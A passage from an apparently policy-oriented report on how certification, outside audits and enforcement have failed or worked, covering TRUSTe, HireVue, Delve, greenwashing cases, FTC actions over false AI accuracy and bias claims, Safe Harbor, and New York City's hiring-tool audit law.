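Edelman's explanation was adverse selection, which Akerlof described in the used-car market. A famous shop doesn't need a seal, but a website that visitors have reason to distrust gains a lot from one. A strict certifier rejects the bad websites that apply, while a lax one approves them, so the websites with its seal end up worse than average. A rival seal, BBBOnLine, had somewhat stricter requirements, and its websites were slightly better than average, so the problem with TRUSTe's seal was probably its low standard rather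 than the idea of a seal.

TRUSTe could partly defend itself by replying that it certified privacy policies and SiteAdvisor measured something else. A website can describe its data practices accurately and still send a great deal of email. But this means the seal covered less than its name suggested, since few visitors who see the word "trust" on a badge will think it refers only to the wording of a policy.

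The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, later brought a case against TRUSTe itself. TRUSTe had told the public that it rechecked certified companies every year, but the FTC alleged in a November 2014 complaint that it had failed to do so in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. The FTC also objected that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe settled, and the final order of March 2015 barred it from misrepresenting its certification process and required it to pay $200,000. That is less than $200 per missed recheck, which may be no more than a proper recheck would have cost.

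### HireVue's audit

HireVue, an American company, sells employers software that scores job applicants from recorded video interviews. Critics had attacked the company for years, especially for analysing applicants' faces. In January 2021 it announced it had stopped using facial analysis, and around the same time it publicised an audit by ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. HireVue quoted the auditors as finding that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

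Alex Engler, then a researcher at the Brookings Institution, read the audit and objected that it did not support such a broad conclusion. ORCAA had examined one use, a ready-made assessment for hiring people early in their careers, but not the facial analysis or the predictions of employees' performance that critics cared most about. The auditors had reviewed documents and talked with people the software might affect, but had not independently tested the model on applicants' data. To compare the announcement with the audit, readers had to request the audit from HireVue and accept the company's terms.

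Nobody has shown that the audit was wrong, and talking to the people affected is a sensible way to find out which harms to look for. HireVue also deserves some credit for letting the public see the report, since most companies publish nothing. But the announcement's phrase "its assessments" misled people, because readers could easily take it to mean all of HireVue's assessments. A small employer with no time to read the audit would have had only the announcement to go on.

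The announcement was misleading in much the same way as the recruitment company's "independently certified AI" brochure would be. To prevent this, an auditor could require in the contract that any advertisement state which product, version and use the audit covered. Companies might resist this, and an auditor who insisted on it would risk losing the work.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies pass security audits. The most common such audit in the United States produces a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security measures. A "Type II" report covers whether those measures worked over a period of time. Business customers often demand one before they buy software. Delve promised to get companies through the process in days instead of months.

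In March 2026, an anonymous author who described themselves as an employee of a Delve client accused it of faking compliance. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, based much of the case on a spreadsheet, leaked the previous December, that linked to clients' draft audit reports. The main allegations are these:

- Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 contained the same sentence about security software, and 492 shared a sentence with the same grammatical error.
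- All 259 Type II reports gave the same conclusions for the same tests, down to a missing verb in the phrase "because there no security incidents".
- Some drafts already contained the auditor's verdict, tests and results although the client had not yet supplied a description of its company or a signature.
- Over six months, more than 99% of clients went through one of two audit firms, which approved the reports without real checks.

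DeepDelver also wrote that Delve had marked security training and background checks as complete for employees who had done neither, and that a web page advertising the client's security was ready to publish before the client had done any work.

Delve denies this. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that licensed auditors test each client's security measures and issue the final reports, and that clients may choose their own auditor. Delve says that similar wording is to be expected because clients adopt a standard set of measures, and that the templates come from the auditors. It describes the pre-filled board minutes as starting points that clients were supposed to correct.

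A standard set of measures explains why two reports would describe the same measures in the same words, but not why they would report the same events. In all 259 Type II reports, the stated result of the test of how a company communicates changes in key staff was that there had been no significant changes. If each company had only a 10% chance of such a change during the period, the probability that none of the 259 had one would be far below one in a billion, so somebody must have written that result without looking at each company.

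Delve says these were drafts, however, and a draft can contain placeholder text that an auditor later replaces. The main dispute is whether the auditors did replace it. If they tested each company and rewrote the results, Delve's fault was a bad drafting practice, but if they signed the drafts unchanged, the reports were false regardless of who wrote them. The signed reports and the auditors' working papers would show which happened. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), an analysis from a security research firm, advises companies that buy such an audit to ask what the auditor sees and when, and to confirm that the auditor designed the tests.

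About two weeks after Delve's first denial, its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, apologised to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* and wrote that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He announced that Delve was dropping audit firms that did not meet its standards, offering free repeat audits to all active customers and halting any automation that touched auditors' work. He also maintained that the posts mixed fabricated claims with data taken out of context, and that an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences to steal the data.

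A company that knew the first audits were worthless would offer repeat audits, but an innocent company might also offer them to calm frightened customers. If the documents were stolen, that would matter legally but would not make them less genuine. Kaushik had confirmed in an email to clients, which DeepDelver reproduced, that the exposed spreadsheet contained links to draft audit reports.

The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported in April that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, had removed it from its directory. Delve's other founder, Selin Kocalar, described this as "parting ways". In a statement quoted in bsykes's *The Delve Scandal*, Lovable, an AI company that Delve had advertised as a customer, said it had moved to a competitor in late 2025 and that a different firm had audited it. No court or regulator had yet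 ruled on whether Delve or the auditors committed fraud.

DeepDelver's account of the client's side is informative even without its claims about Delve. The author's company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate because nobody had time to rewrite them, and it kept quiet when customers received false answers based on those policies. Many of the customers never opened the report. Delve first asked for $15,000, then agreed to $6,000 for a package that included a second certification and 200 hours of security testing. Even at $100 an hour, the testing alone would have cost $20,000, and DeepDelver says it never took place. The cheap pollution audits in Gujarat also raised the suspicion that the price was too low to cover the work.

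### What went wrong in each case

These failures had several different causes, and most of the cases involved more than one.

| Cause | Cases | What would address it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | PIP, TRUSTe, HireVue | A certificate that states what the examiner did not check |
| No testing of the product | PIP, HireVue | Tests on samples that the examiner chooses |
| Payment by the client | All of them, or it would have been for the fictitious implants | Someone else choosing and paying the examiner |
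| Fraud by the client | PIP | Unannounced visits and questions to suppliers |
| Fraud by the certifier | None proven; alleged against Delve and its audit firms | Back-checks and access to working papers |
| Overstated publicity | TRUSTe, HireVue; alleged against Delve | Rules on how companies may advertise an audit |

TRUSTe comes closest to a proven case of dishonesty by a certifier, because the FTC accused it of deceiving the public about its rechecks. But the FTC did not have to prove that anyone at TRUSTe intended to deceive, and TRUSTe settled before any ruling on whether the accusation was true.

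The client paid the certifier in every case here, but clients also pay for nearly all the certifications that go well, so client payment alone cannot explain why these failed. The randomised trial in Gujarat is much better evidence that the way auditors are chosen and paid matters. These cases are more useful for showing which step of a check failed, such as when the auditors never compared gel purchases with production.

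The remedies also don't substitute for one another. Surprise visits would have caught PIP but would have done nothing about HireVue's announcement, because HireVue hid nothing from its auditor. A rule on advertising would have fixed the announcement but would not have protected PIP's customers. An AI regulator that copied only the most famous reform, unannounced audits, would guard against providers that deceive their auditors, but the more common problem may be providers that commission a narrow audit and advertise it as a broad one.

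The failures do not show that self-assessment would have done better. PIP deceived its auditors, but under self-assessment it would have had none, and nobody outside the company would have had any reason to look at its gel purchases before the ruptures began. TÜV Rheinland's approval may, however, have added false confidence. A surgeon who knew that only the manufacturer had vouched for an implant might have been more careful, though most surgeons could not have checked it themselves.

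People study PIP and Delve because something went wrong, or is said to have gone wrong. Thousands of other certified devices have received no press coverage, so a list of scandals can't show how often certifiers fail. Five failures would be an excellent record if half a million certificates had been issued, but not if there were only fifty. Benjamin Edelman's study is the exception. He counted good websites as well as bad ones, so he could calculate that websites with the seal were about twice as likely to be bad as those without it.

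## What enforcement against greenwashing and false AI claims shows

*Environmental claims in the EU* (McGuinn, McNeill and colleagues, 2020), a study for the European Commission, measured how common misleading green claims are. Evaluators searched for environmental claims in a random sample of 1,305 product pages from web shops and 1,616 advertisements. The sample covered 52 kinds of product and service in 15 EU countries.

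Sellers made an explicit claim, in words or with a logo, on 35% of the pages and adverts. The evaluators found at least one explicit claim that might mislead on 23% of all pages and adverts, or about two thirds of those with an explicit claim. The test was loose because the evaluators relied on their own impression of whether a claim was clear, unambiguous, accurate and verifiable. Legally required information, such as the EU energy label, appeared on 7% of all pages and adverts, and the evaluators judged even that inadequate on 2% of the total. Some of the claims they counted as potentially misleading were probably just unfamiliar to them.

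National legal experts then spent about a day on each of 150 claims. They checked whether the claim was clear, whether it was accurate, and whether the seller could back it up on the packaging, on its website or when asked. They counted 80 of the claims as misleading because they failed at least one of these tests. Of those, 31 failed all three, 13 failed only because the seller had too little evidence, and 12 were accurate and well supported but too vague. One packet of pasta was labelled "certified GMO-free", but this referred only to the feed of the hens that laid the eggs. The claim was true but misleading in the same way as the recruitment company's "independently certified AI" brochure.

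The experts had no scientific training and tested no products, and different experts sometimes reached opposite verdicts on the clarity of very similar claims. The 150 claims were also not a random sample, because the team gave priority to claims that the evaluators had already found misleading. Yet the European Commission's *Green claims* page states that 53% of green claims "give vague, misleading or unfounded information", as if the figure covered all green claims. It also states that 40% have no supporting evidence, whereas the study found that most of the unsupported claims had some evidence, but not enough. The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of campaign groups, repeated the "over half" figure in *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier* in September 2026. The best-known statistics on greenwashing therefore overstate the study's findings, even when quoted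 by organisations with nothing to sell.

The 23% figure is better than the 42% that also circulates, which comes from a sweep of 344 online claims by the Commission and national authorities in late 2020. The authorities had reason to think that 42% of those claims were false or deceptive, but they had started from claims that already seemed dubious, as the newspaper Dawn reported. The sweep's more useful result is that in most cases the trader had not given consumers enough information to judge whether the claim was accurate.

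### Funds that were less green than advertised

Anyone who obtains an investment fund's list of holdings can compare it with the fund's brochure. Mercer Super, an Australian pension provider, told savers that its "Sustainable Plus" options excluded companies involved in alcohol, gambling and carbon-intensive fossil fuels such as thermal coal. But the options held shares in 15 alcohol producers, 19 gambling companies and 15 companies that extracted or sold such fuels. Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, sued in February 2023, and in August 2024 the Federal Court ordered Mercer to pay A$11.3 million.

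Vanguard's Australian business described one of its bond funds as "ethically conscious" and said that the fund's index screened out issuers with significant business in fossil fuels, among other things. But the research behind the index did not cover many of the issuers, and some of these unscreened issuers had ties to oil and gas. Vanguard found the problem in 2021 and reported itself. ASIC still took it to court, and in September 2024 the judge set a penalty of A$12.9 million. Vanguard seems to have believed its own description for more than two years, so this was greenwashing without any plan to deceive. It had relied on an index provider's screening without finding out how much the screening covered.

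The claims of DWS, Deutsche Bank's asset manager, were harder to check. In its annual report for 2020, DWS counted €459 billion, more than half of the money it managed, as "ESG integrated", meaning its staff weighed environmental, social and governance factors when choosing investments. Outsiders can see what a fund bought but not what its analysts considered. In August 2021 DWS's former sustainability chief, Desiree Fixler, said publicly that the report had misrepresented the firm's use of these factors. In its next annual report, DWS used a stricter definition and counted €115 billion.

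ESG Today's *Deutsche Bank's DWS Fined $27 Million for Greenwashing* reports that German police raided DWS's Frankfurt offices in May 2022 and that its chief executive resigned the next day. In 2023 DWS agreed to pay $19 million to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had found that DWS's American subsidiary did not properly carry out the ESG policy it described to clients. Some reports, such as ESG Post's *German asset manager DWS fined €25 million for greenwashing claims*, give the American payment as $25 million, but that figure includes $6 million that settled a separate matter about money-laundering controls.

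Frankfurt prosecutors fined DWS €25 million in April 2025. According to AFP's *German asset manager DWS fined 25 mn euros for 'greenwashing'* (2025), they objected that DWS's claims that it was a "leader" in ESG and that ESG was "an integral part of our DNA" did not correspond to reality. DWS accepted the fine and admitted that its marketing had been "sometimes exuberant". Banking Dive reported that the prosecutors found "negligent infringement", so they did not treat the case as deliberate fraud.

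| Case | How the problem came out | From first misleading statement to penalty | Penalty | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercer | The regulator compared claims with holdings | Roughly 3 years | A$11.3 million | Under 0.02% of the money Mercer managed |
| Vanguard | The company reported itself | 6 years | A$12.9 million | About 5 years of fees from the fund |
| DWS, United States | A former executive spoke out | 5 years | $19 million | About 0.002% of the money DWS managed |
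| DWS, Germany | The same executive, followed by police raids | Nearly 5 years | €25 million | About two weeks of DWS's 2024 profit |

Vanguard's penalty was heavy for a fund that held a little over A$1 billion and charged about 0.26% a year, or A$2.6 million, though this comparison is rough. The German fine on DWS was light in comparison. Claims Journal's *Deutsche Bank’s DWS Pays $27M in German Greenwashing Case* (2025) notes that it did not affect the quarter's results because the company had already set the money aside. The fall in DWS's share price and the loss of its chief executive probably did more harm to the company than the fine.

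DWS did not get away with advertising words as vague as "leader" and "DNA", but holding it to account took an insider who knew the internal records and prosecutors who could seize them. The recruitment company could safely claim that "fairness is in our DNA" for as long as nobody inside the company objected in public.

### Banning bad labels or checking claims first

The EU planned two laws against greenwashing. Directive (EU) 2024/825, known as the Empowering Consumers Directive, took effect on 27 September 2026. The proposed Green Claims Directive would have gone further by requiring an independent check before a company could publish an environmental claim.

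Under the first law, for example, a company can no longer sell a product as "green" or "eco-friendly" without evidence, and an airline can no longer advertise a flight as carbon neutral (Gros, 2026, *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing*). The directive also bans what CMS's *The EU Green Claims Directive* calls unreliable sustainability labels. A label is now lawful only if a public authority set it up or it rests on a certification scheme. Such a scheme must be open to all traders on fair terms, and a third party independent of both the scheme's owner and the trader must monitor compliance.

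A shampoo maker therefore can't design its own green leaf and print it on the bottle. McGuinn and colleagues had found that independent certification made claims much clearer, and that producers' own logos were a particular problem. The directive covers only voluntary labels, so it doesn't apply to the CE marking, which is mandatory. As a result, EU law now requires an outside check for a voluntary leaf on a shampoo bottle, but not for the mandatory CE marking on most software that ranks job applicants.

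Two parts of the directive may also affect AI marketing. Its definition of a sustainability label covers social characteristics, which according to its preamble include equal treatment, so a company's own "fair AI" seal could plausibly fall under the ban. The directive also forbids companies from presenting a legal requirement for every product in a category as a special feature of their own. That rule would cover a company that advertised AI Act compliance as a reason to prefer its product over others in the same category. But both rules protect only consumers, not employers who buy a hiring tool. No court has had time to rule on either point.

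The European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green claims* describes the Green Claims proposal of March 2023, which would have required companies to support each explicit environmental claim with recognised scientific evidence, say whether it covered the whole product or only part, and show that the claim went beyond existing legal requirements. An accredited independent body would then have verified the claim before publication. Parliament approved its version in March 2024 by 467 votes to 65, with 74 abstentions. In June 2024 national governments added a simpler route for less complex claims, with no outside verifier.

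The two sides were close to a deal a year later. On 20 June 2025, three days before the planned final round of talks, the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal, a move Euronews called a surprise. The centre-right European People's Party, the largest group in Parliament, had written to the Commission two days earlier to ask for the withdrawal. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Announces Intention to Withdraw EU Green Claims Directive Proposal* (2025) quotes the party's complaint about "overly complex" procedures. Two groups further to the right also sent letters, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission announces that it intends to withdraw its proposal*. The Commission objected in particular that the negotiators might extend the rules to about 30 million very small firms, which its own text had partly exempted. Italy then dropped its support, and the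 talks never resumed.

The Green Claims proposal was stalled for more than a year but not withdrawn. On 4 November 2026, the European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) proposed to withdraw legislation that had failed to win enough support from Parliament and governments. Bonini (2026), in *EU to continue its simplification efforts in 2027*, counted 18 such proposals. The Green Claims proposal was among them, which WKÖ (2026), the Austrian chamber of commerce, welcomed.

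WKÖ's objections are reasonable, though it represents companies that would have paid for the checks. Some claims would have needed an analysis of the product's whole life cycle, verifiers would have charged fees, and companies would have waited for approval. WKÖ predicted that companies would stop making green claims. In Lyon and Maxwell's model of greenwashing, some firms also stop when penalties are heavy. This is less harmful than making false claims, but it also deprives buyers of true ones.

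The same objection is weaker for high-risk AI. A shampoo maker can avoid the cost of a check by making no environmental claims, and shoppers lose little. The provider of a hiring tool must declare compliance before selling it, so it can't avoid a check by making no claim. An outside check would still take time and money.

### Performance claims for AI products

American regulators have brought most of the known cases over false claims about AI. Many concern claims that a product used AI at all, or promises of easy profits to people starting a business. Four cases are more useful here because the company made a testable claim about accuracy, bias or safety.

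Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged in April 2025 that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general writing. Random guessing would score 50% on an even mix of human and AI texts. The model had been trained mainly on academic writing, so even a good result on academic papers would have been little evidence that it worked for a blogger or a marketing agency. A student or freelance writer whom the tool wrongly accused could not have known how unreliable it was.

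Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners to schools and stadiums. It advertised that they used AI to detect weapons while ignoring harmless objects such as laptops and water bottles. According to the FTC's complaint of November 2024, a scanner at one school missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another. After the school made the scanner more sensitive, the false alarm rate rose to about 50%. Evolv's claim was about both missed weapons and false alarms, and almost any scanner can reduce one by allowing more of the other.

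Evolv could also cite an outside test by a university centre, which had examined the scanner for a fee. The BBC reported in 2022 that the centre's full report recorded the scanner missing a large knife in 10 of 24 attempts. The public version left those results out. This is the selective disclosure that Lyon and Maxwell modelled. The outside test did not help the schools, because Evolv could influence what they read.

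IntelliVision claimed that its face-recognition software had "zero gender or racial bias" and was trained on millions of faces. In December 2024, the FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for the claim about bias and had trained the software on images of only about 100,000 people, along with generated variants of those images. The FTC cited tests by a US government laboratory in which the software's error rates differed by sex and region of birth.

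Bias has several reasonable definitions, so IntelliVision could have argued that it meant one its software satisfied. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later its chairman, addressed this in a separate statement supporting the case without committing the agency to any definition. He argued that a company with a particular meaning in mind should say so, and that one that leaves the word open must be able to support every reasonable reading of it. This partly answers the objection that safety-washing is an empty charge because safety has no agreed measure. A regulator can ask a company what it meant by a term like fairness, and for the numbers to support the claim, without settling the definition itself.

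Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals an AI that summarised patients' records. It advertised a rate of "severe hallucinations", or seriously wrong statements made up by the AI, of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general found the figures likely inaccurate and settled with the company in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed either to explain to customers how it defined and calculated such figures or to have an independent auditor assess them.

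To be 95% confident that its rate of severe errors is below 1 in 100,000, a company has to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that takes a clinician 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. Having a second AI pick out suspicious summaries for a person to read would take much less of the clinician's time, but the estimated rate would then depend on how many errors the second AI misses. A hospital that asked how many summaries Pieces had checked, and how, could have judged the company's claim without access to the software.

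None of the four companies paid a fine. The FTC's general power against deception usually doesn't allow fines for a first offence. The agency can obtain an order, and a company that breaks it risks a penalty of more than $50,000 per violation. Evolv had to let some of its school customers cancel their contracts, which could be costly, but Workado and IntelliVision essentially had to stop making claims they could not support. With an expected fine of zero, any deterrence had to come from lost customers and bad publicity.

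*"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) reports that the FTC brought more than a dozen cases over exaggerated or invented AI capabilities in 2025 and continued enforcement in 2026. Many of the recent cases concern claims made to other businesses, which makes them relevant to vendors that sell to employers. The FTC has also charged companies that supplied others with deceptive sales material. In 2026, investors filed several class actions against listed companies over their claims about their AI.

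The American advertising industry also polices itself, through the National Advertising Division. Protzmann's *AI Washing and the Law* describes how the Division objected to Microsoft's advertising for its office assistant Copilot, which supported productivity claims with users' opinions of their own productivity. People who enjoy using a tool may well overrate how much it helps them, so a survey of satisfied users is weak evidence for claims about output. The Division's decisions are not legally binding, but they are public, and Fleischaker notes that regulators and claimants' lawyers can refer to them.

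The FTC's priorities have changed, though. In December 2025 it cancelled an order from the previous year against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews, saying that the order burdened AI innovation without good reason. The agency had new leadership by then but was applying the same law on deception. A year with few cases may therefore reflect a change of government rather than better behaviour by companies.

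### False claims of self-certified privacy compliance

The closest precedent for false declarations under the AI Act comes from Safe Harbor, a privacy programme that American companies could join from 2000 to receive personal data from Europe. To join, a company declared to the US Department of Commerce that it followed a set of privacy principles. It needed no outside examiner. It could then advertise its membership, and it had to renew the declaration every year. The department published a list of members, and the FTC could take action against a company that made a false claim.

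Chris Connolly, an Australian consultant, compared the list with what companies wrote on their websites. He found 206 companies falsely claiming membership in 2008 and 427 by 2013. The European Commission estimated in 2013 that about 10% of the companies claiming membership were not current members. Many had joined and then forgotten to renew, but their customers still lacked the protection they thought they had.

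The FTC had brought only 10 Safe Harbor cases by late 2013. Even if all of them concerned false membership, that would be about 2% of the companies on Connolly's latest list. The agency sped up after European complaints, announcing 12 settlements in January 2014 alone, and brought about 40 cases in total. The EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbor in October 2015 because of American surveillance, not false membership claims. Its successor, Privacy Shield, had more than 5,000 members and ran from 2016 until the court struck it down in 2020. The FTC brought over 20 cases under Privacy Shield, some against companies that had announced their membership after starting an application but never completed it.

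In nearly all these cases, the company settled, promised not to misstate its membership again, and paid nothing. Very few cases examined whether actual members followed the privacy principles. The exceptions included Google and Facebook, which the FTC was already investigating over wider privacy complaints. An official can prove a false claim of membership with a screenshot and the public list, but needs access to the company's records and a lot of time to prove that a member mishandled personal data.

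Connolly's count of 427 companies is therefore only a minimum for the amount of false self-certification. Those companies misstated their membership, the one fact an outsider could check remotely. The number of genuine members that also signed an unfounded declaration is unknown, even after 15 years of enforcement. TRUSTe, which certified many companies' privacy practices for this programme, was skipping rechecks at the time.

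The AI Act will probably produce a similar split. A provider's claim to have registered its system will be easy to check against the EU database, but it will be much harder to establish whether its self-assessment was any good. Even before the high-risk duties begin, a company that advertises itself as "AI Act compliant" is already subject to ordinary law on misleading advertising.

### Which claims regulators can catch

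Regulators caught companies whose claims gave a number or named something specific. An outsider with a test set or a list of holdings can check whether claims such as "98% accurate", "less than 1 in 100,000" and "excludes gambling" are false. American law also tolerates "puffery", meaning boasts so general that no sensible buyer would rely on them, and phrases such as "responsible AI" may well count. DWS is the exception among the cases here, but its sustainability chief went to the press, which is rare.

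Enforcement also depends on someone noticing the problem, and most of these came to light through an independent test, a stabbing, an insider or the company's own report. Vanguard ended up in court partly because it looked for the fault and admitted it, while a rival that never looked would have faced no case. So the number of enforcement actions can't show which industries or companies are more honest. Settlements are also limited as evidence, because companies such as Pieces and Evolv settled without admitting the accusations, and no judge tested the claims.

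These cases do show that companies sell AI with safety and accuracy claims they can't support, even to well-resourced buyers such as hospitals and school districts. They also suggest that enforcement could backfire. After Workado and Pieces, companies may replace error rates with vague words like "trustworthy", which would lower their legal risk but tell buyers less. The EU has partly prevented this for environmental claims by banning vague praise without evidence, but it has no equivalent ban for claims that an AI system is safe or trustworthy.

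## What happened where the law already requires audits of algorithms

New York City has required outside audits of hiring software since July 2023, more than four years before European providers will have to assess the same kind of software themselves. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

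The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. This law and New York's come closest to a real test of mandatory outside audits for algorithms. Researchers and state auditors have both checked how the New York law works in practice.

### The impact ratio

A New York bias audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor calculates what share of applicants the tool selects in each group by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies customarily treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination that deserves a closer look.

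The rule is unreliable for small groups. Suppose a fair tool selects 40% of applicants from every group in the long run, but only 30 people from one group apply. About 18% of the time, chance alone will push that group's ratio below 0.8.

When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, object that employers set their own cut-offs. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit reports a perfect ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 and 15 of them are men, the ratio for women at that stage is 0.33.

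The audit also doesn't cover age or disability. If the recruitment company's ranking tool disadvantaged older applicants, an honest and competent auditor could follow the New York rules exactly without detecting it.

The law does not require employers to act on a poor result. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.4 can keep using the tool as long as it publishes the number, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Lawmakers were relying on publicity, since applicants could avoid employers with bad ratios, and employers would then demand fairer tools. This works only if employers publish their audits and applicants find and understand them.

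### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could buy the same ranking tool and only one would need an audit, because the other says its recruiters give more weight to the interview. The employer makes this judgement itself, much as a provider under the AI Act can conclude that its system is not high-risk.

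*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) found that industry lobbying had narrowed the law's definition of covered tools so much that most companies considered theirs exempt.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined how many employers had published anything. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each.

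| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The 95% of employers for which the students found no audit were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool is exempt. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have an audit that it is hiding or that it posted where the students did not look. It may also have emailed its notices to applicants, which the students would have missed because they did not submit any applications. Only some of these are violations, and an outsider can't tell which explanation applies to a given employer. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

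They also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City.

The sample came mainly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students also searched only about four months after the law took effect, but a longer search did not find many more audit reports. By early November 2024, after more than a year of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found reports from 31 organisations, some of which were software companies that the law doesn't cover. Only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies had published one. Nearly all of the 500 use software to manage applications, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

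### Why an employer might hide its audit

An employer that breaks the law every day for a year risks up to $547,500 in fines if the city counts one violation per day. But publishing a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue the employer for discrimination, and a large case can cost much more than the fines. The employer's lawyers may well advise it not to publish, especially if the city rarely checks.

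There is some evidence that this happens. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down an audit showing ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

Firms in Lyon and Maxwell's model of greenwashing can hide a failure by seeming not to know the result. In New York, an employer with a bad ratio can pass for one that doesn't use the software, so staying silent does it very little harm.

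### What the auditors said

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people working with the law, most of them auditors, between July and December 2023. The auditors generally liked the law's aim but thought it was poorly designed. They disagreed about what an auditor's role was. Some only calculated the ratios and wrote the report, while others also helped clients prepare for the audit or advised them on how to fix problems. A few of those who sold advice refused to call themselves auditors, because they thought an auditor should not also be a consultant. For some early audits, employers used another department of their own company.

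Auditors constantly had trouble getting data. The law binds the employer, but the company that made the tool often holds the data. Auditors had to persuade that company to cooperate, and it could cite trade secrets or confidentiality agreements. When clients had not recorded applicants' sex or race, some auditors guessed from names, which the rules forbid. One client assumed that half its applicants were women because half the population is.

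One auditor pointed out that the city's guidance gave almost no instructions on how to choose the data, so anyone acting in bad faith could pick the records that gave the best ratios. The auditor had not done this, and the interviews don't show that anyone had. But an outside auditor who can choose the sample has much the same freedom as a provider that chooses its own measure.

The interviewees also described benefits. Some clients had started to document their AI systems properly for the first time, and employees outside the technical teams had started asking questions about them. These accounts come from people who sell audits, and not every auditor with a published report agreed to an interview. Some of the researchers worked for organisations that had campaigned over the rules. Still, the auditors' criticism is more believable because they had a commercial reason to praise a law that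 created their market.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits in 44 reports. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group that has criticised the law, but the team published its data and code so others can check the counts.

| Feature | Share of the 116 audits |
|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
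| Sex or race unknown for some applicants | 83% |
| No date for when the employer first used the tool, which the law requires | 86% |
| No indication of which jobs the tool was for | 62% |

The first row seems to contradict Wright and colleagues' finding that only 9 of 386 ratios were below 0.8, mostly because they counted individual ratios rather than reports. Their 13 distinct reports contained about 30 ratios each. If low ratios occur at that rate and are scattered at random, about half of all reports with 30 ratios will contain at least one. Either figure can therefore mislead. An employer could say that 98% of ratios pass, and a campaigner could use the same results to say that half of all audits fail.

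Missing data is a bigger problem. Suppose a tool selects 50% of male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.8. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the true rate for women would be 40 out of 150, and the ratio would fall to 0.53. If all 50 were women whom it selected, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues repeated this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is unlikely because it puts everyone with missing data in one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share that could be below 0.8 fell to 28%.

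The rules also let an auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids publishing meaningless ratios based on a handful of people, but it often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the audit.

About one report in six used invented "test data", which the law allows when there are too few real applicants. In one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores will look fair whatever the tool does, because the tool didn't produce them. Most reports used data from real applicants, but an auditor may pool data from many employers that use the same tool. Readers often could not tell whether an employer's audit included any of its own applicants.

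Companies still advertised their audit results. One software company wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The public version of the audit did not report how many applicants were in each group, or whether any data was missing. Another company's audit relied entirely on test data, and its online dashboard marked every result green. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it did not know the sex or race of most applicants.

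These are clear cases of safety-washing, and they came out of a system of compulsory outside audits. The HireVue audit raised a similar concern, but HireVue had chosen to commission it and could decide what it covered. In New York, the law set a narrow test, and companies advertised the result as if the test had been broad. Journalists made this easier when the law took effect by reporting that companies would have to prove their software wasn't racist or sexist.

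### One problem or seventeen

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it ineffective.

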